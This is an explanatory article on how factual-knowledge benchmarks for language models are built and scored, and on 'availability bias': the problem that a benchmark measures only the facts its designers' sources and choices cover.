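# Availability Bias in Knowledge Benchmarks for Language Models

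## How knowledge benchmarks work

A knowledge benchmark is a set of factual questions with reference answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and count how many it gets right. Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and in the process encodes many facts from the training text in them. Developers publish benchmark scores as evidence of what a model can do. For example, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) cites this score as one sign of how well such models perform. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how the benchmark's creators turned facts into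 questions and how the model's replies were graded.

### Parametric knowledge

Parametric knowledge is factual information that a model can produce from its trained weights, without searching the web or reading documents. The usual test for it goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), in which Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer gave versions of Google's T5 model questions with no accompanying text. They called this "closed-book question answering" because the model had to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz leagues, the smallest version (220 million parameters) answered 29.1% of the official test questions correctly, and the largest (11 billion) answered 50.1%.

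*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text, which lack most of this knowledge. On LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences, an ordinary Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% without any supporting text, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%.

Benchmark designers also want to be reasonably sure that the model had a chance to learn the fact. The parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which nearly every model was probably trained on, and it bars web search during the test. A wrong answer is then more likely to reflect a failure of recall than a gap in the training data.

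### Entities, triples and knowledge bases

An entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a person, city, film or company. Researchers commonly write a fact about an entity as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The predicate is also called the "relation" or "property".

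A knowledge base is a structured collection of triples about many entities. Volunteers maintain the largest public one, Wikidata, which has 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements according to Hu and colleagues. DBpedia, which draws its triples from Wikipedia, has 3.8 million entities and 75 million statements. Users can query a knowledge base directly. For example, the query (Dante, born in, X) returns Florence, or nothing if nobody has entered the fact. A language model has no such table, so someone has to prompt it in words and interpret its response.

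Most people, places and events have little written about them, and together they form the long tail. For example, one question in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college team, in the 2017–18 season (25). In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) roughly measured an entity's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. They drew half their questions from the most popular quarter of triples in each subject area and half from the least popular quarter. Models from 2023 did much worse on the unpopular half.

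### Filling in the blank: the LAMA probe

The oldest way to test whether a language model knows a fact, such as the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), is to remove the object and have the model complete the sentence "Dante was born in ___." Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to test whether a model could stand in for a knowledge base. Their benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), drew on Wikidata triples, birth and death facts from Wikipedia, common-sense statements and 305 reading-comprehension questions. For each Wikidata relation, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and a program filled in the subject.

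The model then ranked some 21,000 candidate words by their probability of filling the gap. Each answer had to be a single unit of the model's vocabulary. Under the main scoring rule, which Petroni and colleagues call precision at one, the model scored one if it ranked the reference answer first and zero otherwise. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, another native of Florence, Google's BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, although the two had the same log probability to one decimal place (−1.8). It scored zero, but would have scored one if the rule had accepted the reference answer anywhere in the top ten.

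BERT-large averaged 32.3% over the 41 Wikidata relations. It reached 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals and countries, but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects.

Petroni and colleagues found that some templates for the same relation did better than others. They concluded that a model's score is a lower bound on what it knows, since a model that answers wrongly might have answered correctly with another wording. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of Barack Obama's profession, where a model that fails on "Obama is a ___ by profession" may do better with "Obama worked as a ___". Petroni and colleagues compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who types "is-working-for".

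However, some right answers are luck. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they occur as answers for the relation. It scored 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts on which BERT-large scored 32.3%. Part of BERT-large's score could therefore come from favouring common answers, so the score is a strict lower bound only for facts that the model did not guess.

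### Multiple choice and free answers

The same triple can be made into a multiple-choice question: "In which city was Dante born? (A) Rome, (B) Florence, (C) Milan, (D) Naples." The answer is easy to mark because it is a single letter, and the format suits exam material that does not fit into a triple. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measures parametric knowledge with eleven such tests, from school science to medicine, and gives the model only the question and the options. In the Dante question, the model has to recognise Florence, which is easier than producing it. How much easier depends on the wrong options, since Tokyo, Lima and Cairo would be easier to rule out than three Italian cities.

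Guessing is also easy to quantify in this format. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options for the rest. Its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, which gives *k* = (*s* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*). A score of 70% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. The correction is rough because real models can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

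In the free-answer format, the model gets only the question and writes its own answer, so the wording matters more. "Where was Dante born?" can be answered correctly with Florence, Tuscany or Italy. Yuan and colleagues had this problem with "where was Dan Wickline born?", about a comics writer, and changed the question to ask for the city and state. Facts that change need a date, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* has models name the US president in 1995 rather than the current one. The Mandela triple is difficult because he received many awards, and a model that named a different one would also be right. Most designers avoid predicates that allow several correct answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead allows a question to have several verified answers, and distinguishes complete recall (all of them, with no error) from partial recall and failure.

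Early work mostly marked replies by exact matching, in which a program removed capitals, punctuation and articles from the reply and the reference answer, then checked whether the two were identical. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies that this rule had marked wrong, they judged only 62% of them to be wrong. In one case, the model had named the Kennedy Space Center as the place where the US launches space shuttles, but the reference answer was "Florida". Yuan and colleagues accepted known aliases and added a looser rule that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply. MPT-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 3.45% by exact match and 30.35% by the looser rule on the same questions, because it surrounded its answers with extra text.

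Many newer benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a grader for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". If the question were where Dante was born, "Florence" would be correct, "Florence, or possibly Rome" incorrect, and "I don't know" not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. Numerical answers also need a tolerance. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, Haas and colleagues accept anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

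### Precision and recall

A model that stays silent when unsure and a model that always guesses can end up with similar totals, and two measures tell them apart. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the reference evidence supports. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's statements cover. Both are easiest to see with the kind of prompt that Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, use, which asks a model for everything it knows about an entity. Suppose a model replies with ten statements about Dante, of which the evidence supports eight, and that these cover six of the twenty facts on a reference list. Precision is 80% and recall 30%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.44, and so punishes a model that is strong on one measure and weak on the other. (The "precision at one" of LAMA is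 something else: simply the share of questions answered correctly.)

Wei and colleagues use similar measures for fixed questions. In place of recall, they use the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and in place of precision, the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. Claude did better on attempted questions, answering 44.5% correctly compared with about 38% for GPT-4o.

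### Knowledge or belief?

Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled in the blank correctly, which is a weaker standard than philosophers usually use. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) set out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and interpreted the LAMA method as a loose version of one of them, which defines knowledge as true belief. The strict version also requires the belief to be consistent with the believer's other beliefs. When they tested a small Llama 3 model, it affirmed that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under the strict definition, though it does under a more pragmatic one that requires only that the belief mostly lead to correct predictions.

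They also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, on whether language models currently know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the sceptical case that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the question somewhat less pressing by distinguishing a model's knowing about the world from our learning about the world by using the model, as we can with an encyclopaedia even though it knows nothing.

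Some researchers prefer the word "belief" to "knowledge". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) chose it in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* because the traditional account of knowledge requires justification as well as truth, and it is hard to say what justifies a model's output. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a belief as a proposition the model considers true, whether or not it is true.

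Whether models have stable beliefs is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has shifted. Hase and colleagues found that small models, with about 100 million parameters, gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested newer models in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. In each field, they asked about 500 cases, using 16 differently framed prompts for each case. They used a model's replies to some of the prompts to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining replies. The predictions ranked replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. The cases all concerned uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, so the result gives more support to speaking of models'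 beliefs in general than to any conclusion about recalled facts, such as Dante's birthplace.

Knowledge here has a behavioural sense, meaning what a model states under a specified prompt. Whether each statement is true is checked separately. Fierro and colleagues object that counting whatever a model asserts as known erases the difference between knowledge and belief, and 84% of the philosophers in their survey rejected the definition closest to this one. Hu and colleagues accept this consequence for the statements they collected from GPT-4o-mini, and remark that "belief base" would be as good a name for the collection as "knowledge base". The advantage of the behavioural sense is that anyone can observe a statement and check it, whatever they think goes on inside the model.

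Among the 41 triples that GPT-4o-mini produced about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, Hu and colleagues found an error in his number of children, which was off by one. A benchmark with no question about Bush's family would have missed both this false belief and the true statements beside it. They call this limit availability bias.

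## What availability bias means for a benchmark

The term "availability" comes from psychology. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone may estimate the divorce rate in their town by recalling divorced acquaintances. This shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. But other factors also make examples easy to recall, and these bias the judgement in a predictable direction.

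Fame is one such factor. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. The famous people were women in two lists and men in the other two. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

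### From psychology to benchmarks

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied the term to tests of language models in *GPTKB*, a differently titled version of their paper on GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. They argued that benchmarks reveal what a model knows or believes only about topics the experimenter already had in mind. Their follow-up, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), says such tests cover only knowledge "already anticipated by the experimenters". *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) credits Hu and colleagues with the point, and *Mining the Mind* (2025) repeats it. Giordano and Razniewski add that a high score does not imply broad knowledge. Simon Razniewski, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, is an author of all five papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

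The term "availability bias" only partly fits a benchmark. Tversky and Kahneman described an error in a person's estimate, and a benchmark makes no estimates. The error comes instead from designers, who ask about what comes to mind, and from readers, who then treat the results as if they covered the whole subject.

Availability bias could affect how designers choose questions, since famous people come to mind more easily as subjects. However, Hu and colleagues did not study how designers choose their questions. Designers plausibly rely on what comes to mind when they write questions by hand, but this is much less likely when a program picks triples from a knowledge base.

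Readers of a benchmark score can make the kind of error that availability bias produces, a wrong estimate of a total. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions in particular, and evaluators report the number because they expect it to generalise. But readers get the questions from a publication and not from memory, so ease of recall, which matters a good deal in the psychology of availability bias, has no part in their mistake. According to *CogBias* (2026), later experiments by Schwarz and colleagues showed that the feeling of easy recall, and not only the examples recalled, affects judgements.

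The word "bias" can also mislead by suggesting an error in a particular direction, like the error towards the famous in the experiment with names. Hu and colleagues' definition implies only that we cannot tell from the score whether a model would do better or worse on the facts that nobody asked about.

### What a score can and cannot measure

Three sets make the claim precise. Let *K* be the facts that a model knows. Let *F* be the sampling frame, the source from which the designers take their questions, such as Wikidata or a collection of exam papers. Let *Q* be the questions they actually ask, all of which come from *F*. Part of *K* usually lies inside *F* and part outside it. (A model's false beliefs form another set, to which the same reasoning applies.)

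The model's accuracy on the whole frame is

*a* = |*K* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|,

where the bars mean "the number of facts in" and *K* ∩ *F* is the set of facts in both *K* and *F*. Its benchmark score is |*K* ∩ *Q*| / |*Q*|. If the designers choose *Q* at random, so that every fact in *F* has the same chance of selection, the score is an unbiased estimate of *a*: over many such draws, it would average out to *a*. For a model with 80% accuracy on a frame of 500 facts, a random draw of 100 questions gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Asking all 500 questions brings it to zero.

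The model's total knowledge, however, is

|*K*| = |*K* ∩ *F*| + |*K* \ *F*|,

where *K* \ *F* is the part of *K* outside the frame. The score is evidence about |*K* ∩ *F*| only. It is compatible with any value of |*K* \ *F*|, from zero to many millions, and more questions from the same frame do not narrow the range.

Suppose that two models take a test whose frame holds 500 facts, and that the designers ask about all of them:

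| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known inside the frame | 400 | 450 |
| Benchmark score | 80% | 90% |
| Facts known outside the frame | 600 | 50 |
| Total facts known | 1,000 | 500 |

B wins by ten points, although A knows twice as much. Both scores are correct. A knows more in total because its lead outside the frame (550 facts) is larger than B's lead inside it (50 facts). If there were 2,000 facts outside the frame, A would score about 30% and B about 2.5% on a random sample of them. On a random sample of all 2,500 facts, A would score about 40% and B about 20%.

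These invented numbers show that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The reversal could not happen if models that score higher on facts inside the frame always scored higher on facts outside it too. People who read a leaderboard as a ranking of general knowledge assume something like this, and whether they are right is an empirical question.

Better statistics can improve the step from *Q* to *F*. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose questions for a new one. In the experiments, this gave estimates as precise as a uniform random draw with up to five times fewer questions. But the method treats benchmarking as inference about a finite population, so its guarantees cover only the model's accuracy on the existing pool of questions.

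The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation in *New Report* (2026). The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second measure has to account for chance in which questions the designers included. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions *similar* to those in the benchmark, which is roughly what *F* means here. For a benchmark of organic chemistry questions, it would not cover questions about a person's hobbies.

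All this assumes a random *Q*. If designers choose by hand, the score can also be wrong about the frame itself. Let *N* be the number of facts in *F* and *n* the number of questions. For each fact, let *π* be its chance of selection, and let *k* be 1 if the model knows it and 0 if not. Then

expected score − *a* = (*N*/*n*) × Cov(*π*, *k*),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the facts that designers tend to choose are also the ones that the model tends to know. Suppose that half of the 500 facts concern famous people and half obscure ones, and that a model knows 90% of the famous half and 70% of the obscure half. Its accuracy on the frame is 80%. If 75 of the 100 questions concern famous people, its expected score is 85%.

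This error is the closest counterpart to Tversky and Kahneman's fame effect, because fame makes a fact both easier for a designer to think of and more likely to be in the model. The designers can correct it without asking the model any new questions. They know that half the frame is famous and half is obscure, so they can give the two halves' scores equal weight and get back to 80%. Weighting cannot correct for the omission of *K* \ *F*, because the facts in it had no chance of being selected.

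### How it differs from similar problems

Pollsters call a version of this problem undercoverage. A telephone survey misses people without telephones, no matter how many numbers the interviewers dial. In the same way, facts outside *F* are missing however large *Q* is. Pollsters can often use a census to find out which groups they have missed and how large those groups are, but nobody has a comparable record of what a language model knows. Each model also has its own *K*, so the same frame can cover one model's knowledge much better than another's. In the example above, the frame covers 90% of what B knows but only 40% of what A knows.

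Test theorists have a broader notion, "construct underrepresentation", which Messick describes in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). It occurs when a test is too narrow to cover important parts of the quality, or "construct", it is supposed to measure. An example would be an algebra exam used to test mathematics in general. Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, B's 90% is a valid measure of accuracy on 500 facts, but it is invalid to conclude from it that B knows more than A.

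Availability bias is therefore a kind of construct underrepresentation if the construct is everything a model knows, but it is not a problem if the construct is the frame. The newer term also identifies a cause, the limits of what designers think of, which makes the problem harder to fix. Someone who wrote a mathematics test with only algebra can check the syllabus and add geometry, but benchmark designers have no list of the facts they failed to think of.

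Giordano and Razniewski list availability bias separately from two better-known faults of benchmarks, leakage and saturation. Leakage means that the questions and answers are in a model's training data, often because the designers published them online. The model may then do better on *Q* than on the rest of *F*. Messick called the equivalent in human testing "construct-irrelevant easiness" and gave the example of a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know well. New questions from the same frame would fix leakage, but *K* \ *F* would remain unmeasured.

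Saturation means that the best models all score near the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) connects saturation with availability bias, pointing out that a model scoring above 90% on MMLU can look finished while large areas of its knowledge remain untested. The two problems are independent, though. Harder questions from the same frame would spread the scores out again without covering any new topics, and a benchmark on which every model scores 30% has just as much availability bias as an easy one from the same frame.

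Sensitivity to wording differs from availability bias because it affects facts that the benchmark does include. A model that gives Obama's profession under one phrasing but not another has unexpressed knowledge, which it was asked for but did not state. Availability bias concerns unqueried knowledge, which the model was never asked for. Removing the list of questions helps only with unqueried knowledge. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that extracts a knowledge base from any model, has no such list, but it describes the result as a lower bound on what the model holds because wording still matters.

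Some researchers use "availability bias" to describe models rather than benchmarks. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), it means a model's tendency to favour information that is common in its training data. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human cognitive biases, including the availability heuristic. For each bias, they compared a model's choices in two versions of a management decision that differed in the detail meant to trigger the bias. They found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. Such biases are a separate matter from how well a benchmark covers what a model knows, since even a perfectly rational model could know many facts that no benchmark includes.

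### Three hard cases

Under Hu and colleagues' definition, the bias comes from the limits of the experimenter's foresight, whereas under the set notation it comes from the frame. These are the same for questions that someone wrote from scratch, because the frame is whatever the writer could think of. They differ when designers leave the choice of questions to something else. Imagining a second team of designers who use the same source and procedure helps distinguish them. If the second team's benchmark could favour quite different kinds of facts, the designers' imagination contributes to the bias. If it would differ only by chance, any remaining gap comes from the frame.

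If two teams each drew questions at random from all of Wikidata, their questions would differ, but a model's scores on them would differ only by chance. A question about Matija Radović could appear without any designer having thought of him. The draw would still miss entities that Wikidata lacks, and there are many. In GPTKB v1.5, the knowledge base that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1, only 43% of the subjects have an entry in Wikidata, while a web search could verify that 85.3% of them exist. At least 42% of the subjects are therefore verifiable but absent from Wikidata, even if every subject with an entry was among those verified. The true figure depends on how well names were matched, since an entity that Wikidata lists under another name would look absent.

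Wikidata also limits the kinds of facts that can come up. In the earlier knowledge base from GPT-4o-mini, Hu and colleagues found 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, and they report that Wikidata has no property for either. They note that the two collections' relation names do not align perfectly, so some of the difference may come from naming. Wikidata's volunteers chose which properties to create and which entities to describe, and the benchmark's designers inherit the limits of what those volunteers thought to include.

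Few teams would use such a draw unfiltered. Giordano and Razniewski built their benchmark by drawing Wikipedia titles at random until they had 10,000 suitable ones. They rejected articles with fewer than 2,000 characters and entities with fewer than ten statements in Wikidata, then had a language model reject entities that were ambiguous, uninformative or otherwise unsuitable. These rules are sensible for a test that needs evidence to check answers against, but they restrict the sampling frame to the better-documented part of Wikipedia, which is already a narrow frame. When Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia, Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of a random sample of its subjects, though some of the others may not exist, since a model can invent subjects as well as facts. Filtering also brings back a little of the designers' judgement, since a second team might have set the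 limit at 500 characters, but they are judging how much documentation a subject needs rather than what is worth asking.

Questions taken from user logs depend on what thousands of users thought to ask, rather than on what the designers thought of. Google's Natural Questions, for example, consists of real search queries, so a fact that nobody has wondered about will never appear in it. Such a benchmark is therefore a narrow test of everything a model knows, and a topic's fame probably affects which questions it includes at least as much as it affects a designer's list.

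A company may only want to know how often its model will answer its own users correctly. For that purpose, a random sample from a recent log of their queries leaves almost no gap between the questions tested and the questions the company cares about. Repeated queries should count each time they occur, because a question that a thousand people ask matters more to the company than one that a single person asks. The designers' own choices affect the sample only if they edit the log, for instance by dropping queries that have no short reference answer.

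Whether enlarging a benchmark reduces availability bias depends on where the new questions come from. Going from 500 to five million questions within one frame reduces the sampling error but leaves *K* \ *F* unchanged. If the designers add new sources and subjects, *F* grows and the gap shrinks.

Many large benchmarks grow in a third way, by combining a few question templates with a long list of entities. A test with a million subjects for each of LAMA's 41 Wikidata templates would have 41 million questions, but none about hobbies unless someone wrote a template for them. Designers choose which relations the templates cover, even when a program picks the entities, and another team could easily have chosen different relations. A very large benchmark can therefore still have availability bias in the strict sense, because it covers only the relations its designers thought of.

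Hu and colleagues use the term "availability bias" for all such tests, including those that sample triples from Wikidata. Their definition fits handwritten questions and template lists of any length. It does not fit random samples from all of Wikidata or from an unedited log, because the designers chose the source but did not have to anticipate any of the facts in it. These two benchmarks can still miss much of what a model knows because their source is too narrow, and the remedy is to sample from a broader one.

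## How the choice of questions decides which knowledge is counted

Benchmark designers usually choose a source and then discard facts that are hard to grade, too easy for current models or too poorly documented to check. Each decision usually has a sensible reason, but it also changes which knowledge counts toward a model's score.

### Source

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), partly because models see a great deal of specialised material in training that no benchmark then assessed. To address this, they covered 57 subjects that people study, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test used by many American graduate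 schools.

This procedure includes whatever examiners think is worth teaching, if someone has put it online for free. In one question, students must identify the damaged blood vessel responsible for a man's low calcium level after a thyroid operation. They would never have come across a question about who founded a regional bus company, because no course teaches that. MMLU also contains questions that test more than stored facts, such as how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%. Leading models now exceed 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

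Wikidata has plenty of facts that no examiner would ask about, but designers still have to decide which of its subjects and relations to use. LAMA's Wikidata questions cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, kept LAMA's 41 relations but dropped this restriction. For each relation, they drew up to 100,000 subjects at random from Wikidata, and they kept answers of any length, not only LAMA's single vocabulary units. They called the result WD-KNOWN. (Razniewski is a co-author of this paper too.)

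They then ran Google's BERT on both benchmarks. For each relation, they kept as many of BERT's most confident answers as they could while at least 90% were correct, then measured the share of all the facts that these answers covered. That share fell from 60% on LAMA to 1% on WD-KNOWN for the capitals of places, and from 86% to 3% for the makers of products. For people's native languages, it fell only from 68% to 61%, probably because BERT can often guess the language from the person's name.

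About 47% of the answers in WD-KNOWN are longer than one token, and standard BERT cannot produce these, so part of the drop in its score reflects its output format. Much of the rest presumably comes from obscure subjects, since Wikidata lists capitals for districts and former states as well as for countries. BERT dates from 2018 and its scores are out of date, but the experiment shows how much restricting the subjects and answers can change a score when the model and the relations stay the same.

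Yuan and colleagues used 134 relations in FACT-BENCH, over three times as many as LAMA, but were much stricter about individual triples. The subject had to have a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, a stricter version of the rule in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. FACT-BENCH therefore covers more kinds of fact than WD-KNOWN, which includes far more obscure subjects. To avoid questions with several correct answers, they also preferred relations such as "doctoral advisor" to "student of", since a person may have had several teachers.

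Copyright and crawling policies can also narrow the source of a benchmark's questions. When Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, they removed 809 questions, 30% of those left at that stage, because the reference pages belonged to publishers that use controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to limit how AI companies use their sites. A model may still know these facts from other websites or from copies made before the publisher opted out, but SimpleQA Verified does not test them.

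### Answer format

OpenAI paid people, whom it calls AI trainers, to write SimpleQA's questions rather than drawing them from a database. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' evidence came from at least two websites.

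Trainers could make some facts usable by rewording the question. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm where they both worked, so a trainer had to ask for the city or the company. Other facts are hard to fix this way. Reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same Canadian exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues found these two cases among the faulty questions left in the benchmark, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark had faults of this kind.

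SimpleQA's rules favour questions whose answers fit in a few words. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and people's names another 24.1%. Haas and colleagues considered this a flaw because a model that was especially weak on dates would seem to know little in general. They rebalanced the answer types in SimpleQA Verified. Neither version tests whether a model can name all of a composer's pupils or explain why historians disagree about a battle.

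In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all 4,326 SimpleQA questions for cultural narrowness. One of their examples asks in which year the municipality of Sonsón, Colombia, was founded. An official record gives a year, so a grader can mark the answer right or wrong. The question does not cover the history of the place before it became a municipality. Zahra and colleagues write that contested, oral, relational or local knowledge "may not fit this format as easily". They add that this shows only that some kinds of knowledge fit SimpleQA's design better than others, not that SimpleQA systematically excludes such knowledge.

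Requiring a single answer and requiring two websites as evidence exclude different kinds of knowledge. A village's oral tradition may well contain a fact with one undisputed answer, such as who dug the first well, that is excluded only because no two websites record it. Hundreds of websites may discuss a contested fact, but it is excluded because they disagree. If a designer accepted recorded interviews as evidence, the benchmark would include the fact about the well but still exclude the contested one.

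*Whose Facts Count?* also makes the stronger claim that SimpleQA has "structural validity failures". The claim rests largely on a rubric that gives each question up to two penalty points on each of six dimensions, including reliance on English-language sources and insistence on a single truth. SimpleQA's mean penalty was 1.78 out of 12, compared with 0.64 for 50 questions that Zahra and colleagues developed themselves on oral traditions, community knowledge and similar themes.

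The dimension on English-language sources accounts for 1.00 of that 1.14-point difference, because every SimpleQA question received one point on it and every comparison question received none. Under the rubric, only 24% of SimpleQA's questions counted as insisting on a single truth, although OpenAI's rules required a single answer for all of them. Two human raters agreed poorly on three of the six dimensions, even after discussing their differences. The audit's simple counts of countries and sources are better evidence than these scores.

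### Difficulty

While writing a SimpleQA question, the trainer saw answers to it from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Most of the time, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed slightly easier questions. Zahra and colleagues describe the questions as ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with. This slightly overstates the rule, because a question could stay even if three of the four models answered it correctly.

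The effect of such a filter depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose that each of the four answers has the same chance *a* of being right on the questions trainers first think of, and that the mistakes are independent. A question then survives with probability 1 − *a*⁴, and each model's accuracy on the surviving questions is

(*a* − *a*⁴) / (1 − *a*⁴).

If each of the four models answers 80% of the trainers' original questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, their accuracy after filtering is about 66%. If they always make the same mistakes, their accuracy after filtering is zero. Real models are somewhere between these cases, so nobody can calculate a score on the original questions from a SimpleQA score without knowing how much the models' mistakes overlap.

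The filter seems to have selected facts that were hard for the models of 2024 in general, not only for the OpenAI models it was based on. To check this, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used in the filtering, and those did not score very highly either. By September 2025, the best F1 score that Haas and colleagues measured on SimpleQA was 55%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

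Haas and colleagues filtered the questions again and, when choosing among similar ones, preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Correcting faulty questions then made the benchmark easier, so they finally removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, to leave developers more room for improvement. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4% to 55.6%, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

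*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a much harsher filter. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions from their fields. According to the benchmark's web page at Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind it, a short-answer question went to human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and the final version has 2,500 questions.

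Models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it launched in early 2025, largely because the organisers had removed most of the questions that models could answer. Scores have since risen considerably. The top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard stands at 54.8%, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the other organisation behind the benchmark, replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version. Scores can therefore fall from one version to the next even if models have not lost any knowledge.

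The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, then checked each by hand. FACT-BENCH has nearly the opposite rule, that the answer must appear in Wikipedia. Filtering out searchable answers makes sense for an exam meant to test expertise, but it removes many of the facts that a model could have learned from ordinary web pages, and the remaining questions often test reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 144 of the physics questions, excluded those that needed no multi-step reasoning, including questions of pure recall, and kept 99.

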